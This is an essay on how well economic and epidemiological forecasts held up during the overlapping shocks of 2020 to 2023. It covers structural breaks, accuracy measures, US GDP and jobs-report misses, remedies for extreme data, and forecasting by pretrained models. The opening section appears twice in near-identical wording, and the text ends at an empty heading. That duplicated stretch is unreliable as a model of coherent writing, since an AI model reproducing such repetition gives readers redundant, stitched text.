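# How accurate forecasts were when several shocks overlapped, 2020–2023, and what that means for forecasting AI's effects

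## What a structural break does to a forecast, and why several at once are harder

Economic forecasters estimate future values of quantities such as inflation, output and employment. Most fit equations to past data, adjust the results by judgement, and rely on the future resembling the past closely enough for the equations to hold. Between 2020 and 2023 it often did not. A pandemic, supply shortages, a war, an energy shock, high inflation and the fastest rise in interest rates in decades each began before the effects of the previous shock had passed. Those years left an extensive record of how people and models forecast when many things change at once, drawn from professional forecasters, statistical models, prediction markets (exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens) and forecasting platforms (websites that collect and combine people's probability estimates).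 Artificial intelligence (AI) now poses a similar problem, since its effects on work and output are arriving while other disruptions are still under way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2020 | The World Health Organization calls COVID-19 a pandemic, and lockdowns spread across much of the world within weeks |
| 27 March 2020 | The United States enacts a relief package of about $2.2 trillion; another $1.9 trillion follows in March 2021 |
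| 2021 | Ports, container shipping and microchip factories fail to keep up with demand for goods |
| Mid-2021 to late 2021 | The Delta variant of the virus spreads worldwide, and Omicron follows in November |
| 24 February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine |
| 16 March 2022 | The US Federal Reserve starts raising its interest rate from near zero; it reaches 5.25–5.5% in July 2023 |
| August 2022 | Europe's benchmark gas price passes €300 per megawatt-hour, against about €20 in early 2021 |
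| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |

These events affect the economy at very different speeds. A lockdown cuts output within days, whereas firms take months or years to change how they work because of a chatbot. ChatGPT came out when US interest rates had already been rising for eight months, so hiring figures since then combine the effects of both.

### Breaks and location shifts

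A structural break is a lasting change in how a variable behaves, or in how variables relate to each other, which makes past data misleading. A location shift is a structural break that changes the level a variable tends to return to, such as a rise in average inflation from 2% to 6%. A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low.

Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, explain why some breaks do far more damage than others. They define forecast failure as significantly lower accuracy than the model's fit to past data, or its earlier record, would lead one to expect. Share price forecasts may be poor every year without failing in this sense, because share prices are always volatile.

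Their main claim is that location shifts cause systematic forecast failure, while a badly specified model by itself does not. If inflation depends on energy prices and a forecaster leaves them out, the constant in the equation absorbs their average effect as long as they fluctuate around a steady average. The forecasts are less precise than they could be, but right on average, and the imprecision was already visible in how loosely the equation fitted the past. When the average energy price moves, the constant becomes wrong and the forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction.

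Clements and Hendry checked the idea on simulated data for two variables, each of which depends on last period's values of both. They first changed all the intercepts and feedback parameters by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the random noise, while keeping both long-run means fixed. The resulting series were almost identical to those with no break. They then moved only the long-run means, by three standard deviations, and the series changed drastically.

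In 1984 British banks began to offer current accounts that paid interest, and people moved far more money into them. Clements and Hendry took a model of money holdings that had held steady for almost a decade, estimated it on data up to mid-1985, and left out the new interest rate. For the next four years it forecast falling money holdings during the fastest rise on record. Nearly all the outcomes lay outside the 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the outcome 95 times in 100. Like most standard forecasting equations, this one pulled its forecasts back towards the old relationship. When they rewrote it in terms of changes, which removes the old mean, the bias disappeared. They caution that a model that forecasts badly can still be right about the effect of a policy, and that a crude rule doesn't explain anything just because it forecasts well.

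Whether a change counts as a break also depends on the model. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, give the example of an equation with an extra term that switches on at the date of the change. That equation still holds after the change, but it would fail without the term. They list technological change among the usual causes of breaks, along with political, financial and legal change, and they think breaks are generally easier to understand afterwards than at the time.

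Some question whether forecasters should look for breaks. In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, a survey of the field, Rossi (2021) shows that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasts to get better or worse. I read this as mostly compatible with the theory above.

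## What a structural break does to a forecast, and why several at once are harder

Most economic forecasters fit equations to past data on quantities such as inflation, output and employment, then adjust the results by judgement. They rely on the future resembling the past closely enough for the equations to hold, and between 2020 and 2023 it often did not. A pandemic, supply shortages, a war, an energy shock, high inflation and the fastest rise in interest rates in decades came so close together that each began before the effects of the previous one had passed. There is an extensive record of how people and models forecast in those years, when many things were changing at once. It includes forecasts from professional forecasters, statistical models, prediction markets (exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens) and forecasting platforms (websites that collect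 and combine people's probability estimates). Artificial intelligence (AI) now poses a similar problem, since its effects on work and output are arriving while other disruptions are still under way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2020 | The World Health Organization calls COVID-19 a pandemic, and lockdowns spread across much of the world within weeks |
| 27 March 2020 | The United States enacts a relief package of about $2.2 trillion; another $1.9 trillion follows in March 2021 |
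| 2021 | Ports, container shipping and microchip factories fail to keep up with demand for goods |
| Mid-2021 to late 2021 | The Delta variant of the virus spreads worldwide, and Omicron follows in November |
| 24 February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine |
| 16 March 2022 | The US Federal Reserve starts raising its interest rate from near zero; it reaches 5.25–5.5% in July 2023 |
| August 2022 | Europe's benchmark gas price passes €300 per megawatt-hour, against about €20 in early 2021 |
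| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |

These events affect the economy at very different speeds. A lockdown cuts output within days, whereas firms take months or years to change how they work in response to a chatbot. ChatGPT came out when US interest rates had already been rising for eight months, so hiring figures after its release reflect the effects of both.

### Breaks and location shifts

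A structural break is a lasting change in how a variable behaves, or in how variables relate to each other, that makes relying on past data misleading. A location shift is a structural break that changes the level a variable tends to return to, such as average inflation rising from 2% to 6%. A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so it is positive when the forecast was too low.

Clements and Hendry (2008) explain in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* why some structural breaks damage forecasts far more than others. They define forecast failure as forecasts being significantly less accurate than the model's fit to past data, or its earlier record, would suggest. Share price forecasts can be inaccurate every year without failing in this sense, because share prices are always volatile.

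Their main claim is that location shifts cause systematic forecast failure, and that a badly specified model by itself does not. Suppose inflation depends on energy prices and a forecaster leaves them out. As long as energy prices fluctuate around a steady average, the constant in the equation absorbs their average effect. The forecasts are less precise than they could be, but right on average, and the imprecision was already visible in the equation's loose fit to past data. If the average energy price itself moves, which is a location shift, the constant becomes wrong and the forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction.

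Clements and Hendry tested this idea on simulated data for two variables, each of which depends on the previous period's values of both. They first changed all the intercepts and feedback parameters by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the random noise, while keeping both long-run means the same. The resulting series were almost identical to those with no break. When they instead moved only the long-run means, by three standard deviations, the series changed drastically.

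In 1984 British banks began to offer current accounts that paid interest, which made people willing to hold more money in them. Clements and Hendry took a model of money holdings that had held steady for almost a decade, estimated it on data up to mid-1985, and left out the new interest rate. For the next four years its one-quarter-ahead forecasts were for falling money holdings, during the fastest rise on record. Nearly all the outcomes lay outside the 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the outcome 95 times in 100. Like most standard forecasting equations, the model kept pulling its forecasts back towards the old relationship. When they rewrote the equation in terms of changes, which removes the old mean, the bias disappeared. They caution that a model can forecast badly and still be right about the effect of a policy, and that a crude rule that forecasts well is no guide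 to policy.

Whether a change counts as a break also depends on the model. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) describe an equation that doesn't break because it has extra terms that switch on at the date of the change. Without those terms, the same equation goes wrong. They list technological change among the usual causes of breaks, along with political, financial and legal change. They also think breaks are generally easier to understand afterwards than at the time.

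Rossi (2021) argues in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, a survey of the field, that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. The simulation above fits the claim that they are not sufficient, since huge parameter changes had almost no effect there. Performance can also change without a break. A predictor that barely moves for ten years adds little to a forecast in those years, even if its true effect never changes. Rossi recommends tracking how well the forecasts themselves do over time rather than looking for breaks in the parameters.

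### A mean that moves up and then back

Suppose a variable closes half the gap to its mean in each period. It starts at its mean of 2, then the mean moves to 6, so the variable goes to 4, 5 and 5.5. A model with the right speed of adjustment but the old mean forecasts 2, 3 and 3.5 for those periods. It is too low by 2 every time, and will be until somebody updates the mean. A "no change" forecast, which repeats the latest value, also misses by 2 when the shift hits, but then by only 1 and 0.5.

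If the mean then falls back to 2 while the variable is at 5.5, the next value is 3.75. The old model forecasts this value exactly, while the "no change" forecast of 5.5 has an error of −1.75.

Intercept correction, a common repair, does no better when the series falls. It adds a past forecast error to the model's new forecast to offset a suspected location shift, and the inflation of 2021 is an obvious place to try it. Here it adds the old model's latest error of 2, which makes the second and third forecasts perfect and the fourth the worst of all.

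| Period | Mean | Outcome | Error, old model | Error, "no change" | Error, old model with intercept correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.75 | 0 | −1.75 | −2 |

A method that adapts to the first break can fail on the second. This happened slowly with American inflation forecasts. Rossi compares the forecasts of Federal Reserve staff with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running quarterly poll. Both sets of forecasts were too low between 1970 and 1980, when oil prices kept rising, and then too high for two decades.

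The error a break causes also grows with the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) derive the general form of these errors in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*. If only the mean has moved, and a share ρ of any gap from the mean survives each period, a model that keeps the old mean has an average error of (1 − ρʰ) × (new mean − old mean) at a horizon of h periods. With ρ at one half and a shift of 4, the average error is 2 one period ahead, 3 two periods ahead, and close to 4 at long horizons.

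A puzzle about the lockdowns prompted their paper. They fitted a very simple equation, in which each month's output depends on the previous month's, to British monthly GDP for 2019 and 2020, and used it to forecast each month from January 2021 to June 2022. The equation fit the lockdown months very badly but forecast well. Adding seven terms to mark the sudden drops and recoveries of 2020 made it fit that year closely but forecast much worse.

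Their explanation for the first result is that leaving a big shift out of the equation pushes the estimate of ρ towards 1, which makes the equation roughly a "no change" forecast, so the simple model adapted by accident. For the second, they suspect that the lockdowns changed how fast output adjusts as well as its level, and that the seven terms could not capture the change in speed. They propose adding terms that can. They also list overfitting and bad luck as possible explanations, and overfitting is plausible with seven terms and 24 months of data.

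### Measuring accuracy

The mean error shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, regardless of direction. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more.

| Method in the four-period example | Mean error | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
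| Old model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.73 |
| "No change" | 0.44 | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| Old model with intercept correction | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

The method with the mean error of zero missed by 2 twice, in opposite directions, so its errors cancelled out. The same happens with real data. The American inflation forecasts look much less biased when averaged over 1970 to 2000 than they were in any one decade.

The usual check on a forecast given as a range is its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the range. A 90% interval should cover nine outcomes in ten. Clements and Hendry explain that coverage tends to fall sharply after a break because the standard formulas account for random noise and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not for the chance that the mean will shift.

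The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 20% to an event that then happens scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and if it doesn't happen, the score is 0.04. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. It is hard to judge a forecast from one event, because an event with a true probability of 20% happens one time in five.

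These numbers mean little without a benchmark, a simple rule such as "no change" that a serious forecast should beat. An error of one percentage point on inflation is poor in a calm year but very good in 2022. Evaluators usually divide a model's root mean squared error by the benchmark's, so a ratio below 1 means the model did better. In the example, the old model scores 1.73 / 1.44 = 1.20 against "no change", which is 20% worse. It is 51% worse over the first three periods alone and perfect in the fourth, so the result depends heavily on when the evaluation ends. Clements and Hendry also note in their 2010 chapter that, for forecasts several steps ahead, the ranking of two models by squared error can flip when the errors are calculated for changes in a variable instead of its level.

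### What overlap adds

Errors from several shocks can offset each other or accumulate. Suppose four shocks each throw a forecast off by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the total error is the sum of the four variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. If the shocks are independent, the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the six pairs add 6 to the variance, and the standard deviation rises to √10, or 3.16. With a correlation of −0.2, it would be only 1.26. If a forecaster assumes independence when the correlation is really 0.5, a 90% interval will cover only about 70% of outcomes, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. In 2021 and 2022, stimulus, shortages and gas prices all pushed inflation upwards, which is the case where errors accumulate.

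Correlated errors also limit what an ensemble can do. An ensemble combines forecasts from several models or people so that their separate mistakes cancel. If 100 forecasters make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.71, and adding another thousand forecasters barely reduces it. Averaging leaves the common error, which many forecasters make in the same direction at the same time. A location shift that nobody has noticed produces this kind of error. Multiplying the probabilities of several events to get the chance that all of them happen is likewise only correct if the events are independent.

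Shocks also interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, stimulus alone might raise inflation by 1 percentage point and shortages alone by 1 point, but both together might raise it by 3, because people have more money to spend on goods that factories cannot make. Forecasters could not have estimated the extra point from earlier episodes in which only one of the two shocks occurred.

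It also undermines attribution, which means deciding how much of an observed change each cause produced. In this example, removing only the stimulus lowers inflation by 2 points, and so does removing only the shortages. These effects add up to 4 points, but the total change is only 3, and any rule for dividing the overlap between the two causes is a convention.

There may also be too little data. The years 2020 to 2023 contain 16 quarters. Eight shocks have eight separate effects and 28 possible pairwise interactions, so a quarterly model would need to estimate 36 numbers from 16 observations, and infinitely many combinations would fit equally well. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, recognise that models of multiple breaks can easily have more candidate variables than observations, and propose software that searches the candidates in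 blocks and keeps the few that matter. This can work if only a few do matter and they happened at different times. If two shocks hit in the same quarter and faded at the same rate, no search can separate them without outside information, such as data from countries or industries that were hit by only one of them.

### What forecasters can do about breaks

Most remedies give up some precision in normal times in exchange for smaller errors after a break. The simplest is to estimate the model on a shorter window of recent data. This reduces the influence of the old mean sooner, but it leaves fewer observations, so the estimates are noisier. Nobody knows the right length in advance, so forecasters can also average the forecasts from every possible window, which Rossi reports does well in practice. Exponential weighting uses all the data but gives older observations steadily less weight. Robust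 forecasts, such as "no change" and intercept correction, drop or override the old mean.

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, compared several of these methods on simulated data. In one experiment the mean of a series shifts once, and each method forecasts one period ahead, starting shortly before the break. The figures are root mean squared errors relative to a model that uses all the data and ignores the break, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

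| Method | No break | Small shift (0.4) | Largest shift (2.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 20 periods | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.58 |
| Window of 60 periods | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Exponential weighting, fast | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| Exponential weighting, slow | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Test for a break, then move to newer data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The methods that improve forecasts most after a large break also worsen them most when there is no break. Testing for a break first is safe but slow, because the test needs several surprising observations to detect one.

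Their second set of experiments, in which breaks recur at random, is closer to 2020–2023. If the series is a moving level plus noise, fast exponential weighting forecasts best in most settings. If the breaks instead change how strongly each value depends on the last one, fast weighting does worse than every alternative in every setting, while averaging over windows never does worse than ignoring the breaks. Tests on many British and American economic series gave broadly similar results. The authors conclude that "no single method is uniformly superior", but they lean towards averaging over windows because it rarely does much harm. A forecaster in early 2021 could not know which of these two cases the next two years would resemble.

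All of these methods react to breaks that have already happened. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) instead build possible future breaks into the forecast. They treat history as a series of regimes, each with its own parameters, and assume that those parameters all come from one common distribution. They can then use past breaks to estimate how often breaks come and how large they tend to be. The forecast for each future date is a weighted average of what would happen if the current regime continued and if a new one had begun, with more weight on a new regime the further ahead the date is.

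"Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks" found six breaks in the interest rate on US Treasury bills between 1947 and 1997. Its forecasts for 1998 to 2002 had a root mean squared error of 1.36 percentage points, against 2.06 for a model that used the full sample, 2.00 for a five-year window and 2.04 for exponential weighting. The gain is large, but the evidence is thin. It covers one variable, and all 60 monthly forecasts were made at the end of 1997, so one fall in interest rates after 2000 drives much of the result. The method also assumes that the next break will resemble earlier ones, which is a strong assumption when the next break is the first global lockdown.

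Castle, Fawcett and Hendry list six conditions for forecasting a break itself. The break must be predictable in principle, relevant information must exist, the forecaster must have it in time, the model must include it, there must be a workable way to choose that model, and the forecasts must be accurate enough to use. They suggest looking beyond ordinary economic data to "break drivers" such as new laws, wars and changes in technology, but they have no clear-cut example of success in economics. They also mention that if officials believe a warning of a crisis and act in time to prevent it, the forecast is counted as an error.

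## Output and employment forecasts in the first year of the pandemic

The lockdowns of spring 2020 came before the other shocks and had no close precedent in modern economic data. Of these years, 2020 therefore comes closest to showing how accurate forecasts are when a single extreme shock hits.

### US GDP in 2020

In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), released in mid-February, 37 forecasters expected US growth of about 2% a year. They gave a 14.9% chance that GDP would fall in the second quarter, down from 20.8% three months earlier. By mid-May, in the *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), forecasters put that chance at 98.1%.

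The outcomes come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP. BEA (2020) reported that GDP fell at an annual rate of 31.4% in the second quarter of 2020, according to its third estimate, and rose at a rate of 33.4% in the third quarter. The fourth-quarter and full-year figures are from BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter and Year 2020 (Second Estimate)* (2021), and the August forecasts are from the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020). Forecast errors are in brackets.

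| GDP growth, % (quarters at annual rates) | Outcome | February forecast | May forecast | August forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | −31.4 | 2.1 (−33.5) | −32.2 (+0.8) | – |
| Third quarter | 33.4 | 2.0 (+31.4) | 10.6 (+22.8) | 19.1 (+14.3) |
| Fourth quarter | 4.1 | 2.1 (+2.0) | 6.5 (−2.4) | 5.8 (−1.7) |
| Whole year | −3.5 | 2.0 (−5.5) | −5.6 (+2.1) | −5.2 (+1.7) |

An annual rate is how much output would change if one quarter's pace lasted a year, so it exaggerates short swings. Measured from one quarter to the next, output fell 9.0% in the second quarter and rose 7.5% in the third.

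The May forecast for the second quarter was surprisingly accurate, given how widely economists had disagreed a month earlier. In an April survey by the National Association for Business Economics (ThinkAdvisor, 2020), the overall forecast was −26.5%, and the five most optimistic and five most pessimistic forecasts spanned −1% to −50%. By mid-May, though, half the quarter was over and the effects of the lockdowns were visible in the data.

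The rebound was much harder to forecast. In May, forecasters expected output to grow 2.6% in the third quarter, about a third of the actual growth. Even in August, halfway through the quarter, they expected only 4.5%. Taken together, the May forecasts implied that output at the end of 2020 would be 5.5% below its first-quarter level, but it was 1.2% below. Forecasters had treated a largely temporary fall as if much of it would last, which is the error that results when the mean of a series moves down and then back up.

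### The jobs report for May 2020

Forecasts for the US jobs report of 5 June 2020 missed by even more. According to Bloomberg's *Economists Have Biggest Miss Ever in U.S. Jobs-Report Shocker*, the median forecast of 78 economists was a loss of 7.5 million jobs. The first official estimate was a gain of 2.5 million, 10 million above the forecast. Before 2020, the largest miss in Bloomberg's records, which go back to 1996, was 318,000. Economists also expected unemployment to approach 20%, but it fell to 13.3%.

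The most optimistic of the 78 forecasts was for a loss of 800,000 jobs. All of them were therefore too pessimistic, and no way of averaging them could have removed the error.

Much of the error came from relying on unemployment benefit claims, which track layoffs fairly directly but contain little information about rehiring. CNN (2020) reported that some people who lost their jobs may never have filed, while others were stuck in processing backlogs, which would have weakened the usual link between claims and jobs. Other data did show the rehiring. Clock-in records from the company Kronos showed hourly workers returning from mid-April.

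In spring 2020 many employers sent people home and meant to recall them, whereas in an ordinary recession most lost jobs are gone for good. Beach (2020) reported in *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release* that the number of people on temporary layoff fell by 2.7 million in May, while the number of permanent job losers rose by 295,000. Restaurants and bars added 1.4 million jobs that month, after losing 5.4 million in April.

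It is less clear why employers recalled people so early. Beach, who headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), attributed the recalls to a limited resumption of activity. Calculated Risk's *Comments on May Employment Report* (2020) questions this explanation because the survey week in mid-May came before most reopening. It suggests that firms rehired to qualify for the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave businesses money to keep staff on. This is plausible because the payroll survey counts anyone who is paid for any part of the pay period, even if they are not at work (BLS, 2020), so a closed restaurant could add jobs by paying its waiters again.

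Firms may well have used the program, but the separate household survey also points to real reopening. Subtracting people with a job but not at work from total employment leaves 121.8 million people at work in the April survey week and 129.1 million in May. That rise of 7.3 million compares with April-to-May rises of 0.3 to 1.9 million in the previous four years.

Forecasters also had no precedent to learn from. Employers cut almost 21 million jobs in April 2020, and the next largest monthly loss was almost 2 million, in September 1945 (Mengedoth 2020, *Learning About the Labor Market from High-Frequency Data*).

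The official figures themselves relied on models that the pandemic disrupted. The payroll survey does not capture business openings and closings as they happen, so BLS models their net effect. The stable relationship behind that model broke down in March 2020, and BLS revised the model in April. For most household survey series, BLS also switched from proportional seasonal adjustments to adjustments of a fixed size. A 5% reduction would remove 0.3 million people when 6 million were unemployed, but over 1 million when 21 million were, as in May. Interviewers also recorded many laid-off workers as employed but absent. Correcting that would have raised the unemployment rate by about 3 percentage points, which would still have left it below forecasts near 20%.

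After the miss, forecasters had good reason to rely on real-time data such as staff schedules, but these data also had problems. The St. Louis Fed ran a jobs index based on scheduling data from small businesses. MNI, a financial news service, reported that the index indicated 865,000 new jobs for May 2021, while the official figure was 559,000. The index had been far too high for several months, and it overrepresented small shops and restaurants.

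### What a few extreme months do to an equation

Forecasters usually fit equations by least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors, so large errors have a disproportionate influence. If an equation for monthly job growth usually misses by 100,000 and then misses by 20 million, that month adds as much to the sum as 40,000 ordinary months, or more than 3,000 years of data.

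A simple equation can forecast this month's job growth, measured as a deviation from a normal gain of 0.2 million, by multiplying last month's deviation by a persistence coefficient. The least-squares estimate of that coefficient is the sum of each deviation times the one before it, divided by the sum of the squared earlier deviations. If the deviations over 120 ordinary months have a standard deviation of 0.1 million and a persistence of 0.5, the estimate is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5.

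Now add the payroll figures that Beach reported. The deviations were −1.6 million in March, −20.9 million in April and +2.3 million in May.

1. Once April is in the data, March and April add 33.4 to the top of the fraction and only 2.6 to the bottom. Persistence jumps to about 9, and the equation forecasts a loss of 189 million jobs in May, in an economy that had about 130 million.
2. Once May is in the data, April and May add −48.1 to the top and 436.8 to the bottom. Persistence drops to −0.03.
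3. The typical size of the equation's errors rises from under 0.1 million to 1.9 million, so every later prediction interval is about 20 times too wide for a normal month.

Two pairs of months determine the coefficient, and ten years of earlier data barely matter. In larger models the distortion spreads to every coefficient that the extreme months affect. But a persistence near zero isn't always harmful. It makes the forecast for the number of jobs roughly the current number plus normal growth, and the same accident helped Castle and colleagues' simple model of British GDP in 2021.

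In June 2020 the Philadelphia Fed left its econometric model out of a regular report and presented survey forecasts and Federal Reserve officials' projections instead.

### Dropping the months or raising the assumed volatility

The simplest remedy is to leave the extreme months out when estimating the model. *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022) proposes keeping them. A vector autoregression is a set of equations in which each variable depends on recent values of all the variables. The method multiplies the assumed standard deviation of the shocks by a separate factor in each of March, April and May 2020, after which the factor shrinks towards 1 at a constant rate. The data determine the factors and the rate. Dividing each month's error by its factor keeps April from dominating the estimates.

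These are the results for the example above if the factor is 200 in April and 150 in May and its excess over 1 then halves every month. Job growth and typical errors are in millions.

| Treatment of March–May 2020 | Persistence | Forecast for June 2020 | Stated typical error, June 2020 | Stated typical error, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary months | −0.03 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Dropped | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
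| Kept, with higher volatility | 0.49 | 1.33 | 6.5 | 0.09 |

Dropping the months and raising the volatility give almost the same point forecast but very different estimates of its uncertainty. The first official figure for June was a gain of 4.8 million, so both forecasts were too low by about 3.5 million. That miss is nearly 40 times the typical error estimated with the extreme months dropped, but only about half the typical error estimated with higher volatility. Lenza and Primiceri reach the same conclusion with real models, finding that dropping the observations can be acceptable for estimating the coefficients but vastly understates the uncertainty of forecasts.

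Both remedies assume that the economy worked as usual in 2020 and was simply hit harder, but the May jobs report is evidence against that. With a persistence of 0.5, April's collapse implies a loss of about 10 million jobs in May, close to what the economists expected. Employment rose instead, so neither method would have got the sign right. The methods are useful for keeping an extreme episode from ruining later forecasts, but they don't forecast the episode itself.

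### Borrowing errors from 2008

Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanović tried to improve the forecasts during the episode itself, in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery* (2022). Their models use monthly indicators to forecast quarterly US GDP. They looked at how far such models had missed during the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the recovery after it, and added errors of similar size to the 2020 forecasts. This is a form of intercept correction, but the errors come from an earlier crisis and not from the previous few months. (Forecasters later did something similar for inflation, with errors from the 1970s.)

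This remedy worked best of those tested, which included combining forecasts and giving more weight to similar past periods. It brought estimates for the first quarter of 2020 closer to the outcome. It also made forecasts for the following period more pessimistic, with a much slower recovery and a lasting loss of trend growth.

The financial crisis was a useful guide to how badly models miss at the start of a slump, but a poor guide to the recovery from a shutdown. Output rebounded in the third quarter of 2020, and BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) puts average growth from 2019 to 2024 at 2.4% a year. Forecasters in the February 2020 survey, who had not foreseen a recession, expected 2.0% a year to 2023. The May survey's forecasts average only 0.9% a year over the same period.

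### The New York Fed's nowcast

A nowcast estimates growth in the current quarter before the official figure is published, and updates as monthly data come in. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had published one since 2016 but suspended it in September 2021, saying that pandemic uncertainty and volatile data posed problems for the model. The nowcast returned in September 2023 with a new model that allows volatility to change over time and accounts for outliers, an approach similar to Lenza and Primiceri's remedy. The New York Fed therefore published no nowcast in 2022, when inflation peaked and people argued about whether the United States was already in recession.

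### How the models did from 2020 to 2023

Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, test prediction intervals for seven large economies. They take the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) forecasts of growth and inflation, and build an 80% interval by adding and subtracting the third-largest absolute error from the previous 11 years. One extreme year can only move the other errors down a rank, so it cannot widen the interval as drastically as it would under least squares. From 2013 to 2023, the intervals contained close to 80% of outcomes. The table gives their coverage for 2020 to 2023 alone.

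| When the IMF made the forecast | GDP growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn of the same year | 44% | 64% |
| Spring of the same year | 56% | 40% |
| Autumn of the year before | 36% | 36% |
| Spring of the year before | 40% | 24% |

Each figure is based on 25 outcomes, and the countries moved together, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The shortfall is still too large and consistent to be noise. Becker and colleagues warn that any method looks bad when judged on a period chosen for being extreme. Comparing methods over the same years is fairer. Simple statistical models had wider intervals and covered more outcomes. But on a measure that combines interval width with the size of the misses, the IMF-based intervals scored better for GDP at three of the four horizons and worse for inflation at three of the four. Their slow adjustment helped after 2020, when the huge GDP error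 did not recur, but hurt after 2022, when large inflation errors did recur.

Becker and colleagues also ran into the estimation problem. They used a vector autoregression with fixed coefficients because a more flexible version, whose coefficients and volatility can drift over time, broke down for some countries, including France and Britain, after the extreme growth rates of 2020.

Pretrained time-series models, a newer type of forecasting model, are neural networks that developers train on large collections of data, such as electricity use, traffic and sales, and then apply to other series without re-estimating the coefficients. Data from April 2020 can still distort a forecast as an input, but they do not change the coefficients.

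In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) tested six large language models on more than a hundred monthly US series. Only three, from Salesforce, Google and Amazon, could compete with a simple equation that predicts each variable from its own past values. Those three were about as accurate as standard econometric models or slightly less so, and occasionally produced an unreasonable forecast. At short horizons, their errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the econometric models, so combining the two kinds of model gave the most accurate forecasts.

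The pretrained models did relatively better after the pandemic, but this may not mean that they cope better with breaks, because their training data include the pandemic and the years after it. The listed training data for several models also include many of the series in the test. Carriero and colleagues point out that researchers usually cannot retrain the models on data up to a chosen date, so a good forecast for 2021 could reflect skill or training on data from 2021. Forecasts published before the outcome avoid this problem. Becker and colleagues have registered theirs in advance since October 2024 and plan to evaluate them in 2029.

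## COVID-19 case and death forecasts

Economists in 2020 had to forecast the effects of one extreme shock, while epidemiologists had to forecast a virus that kept changing in a population whose immunity and behaviour were also changing. The epidemiologists' forecasts are unusually easy to check, because from April 2020 many of them filed weekly forecasts in public archives, in a common format, before anyone knew the outcomes.

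### The US Forecast Hub

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and anyone could submit forecasts. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated the death forecasts in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. The paper's many coauthors include forecasters from universities, Google, Microsoft, Los Alamos National Laboratory and two high schools.

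Teams forecast weekly reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths, mostly one to four weeks ahead. For each state and week, a death forecast gave 23 percentiles of the predicted number of deaths, from the 1st to the 99th, and pairs of these form prediction intervals. The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most models relied on particular assumptions about both. Only 7 of the 28 models in the death evaluation explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change.

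The Hub combined the teams' forecasts into an ensemble, which the CDC published. At first it averaged the teams' figures at each probability level, and from late July 2020 it took their median. It gave every team equal weight. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) explain these choices in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. Software errors and faulty assumptions sometimes produced extreme forecasts, which have little effect on a median. Some models went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks, so past accuracy was a poor basis for weights.

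The benchmark was a "no change" forecast, with intervals whose width came from past week-to-week changes.

### The weighted interval score

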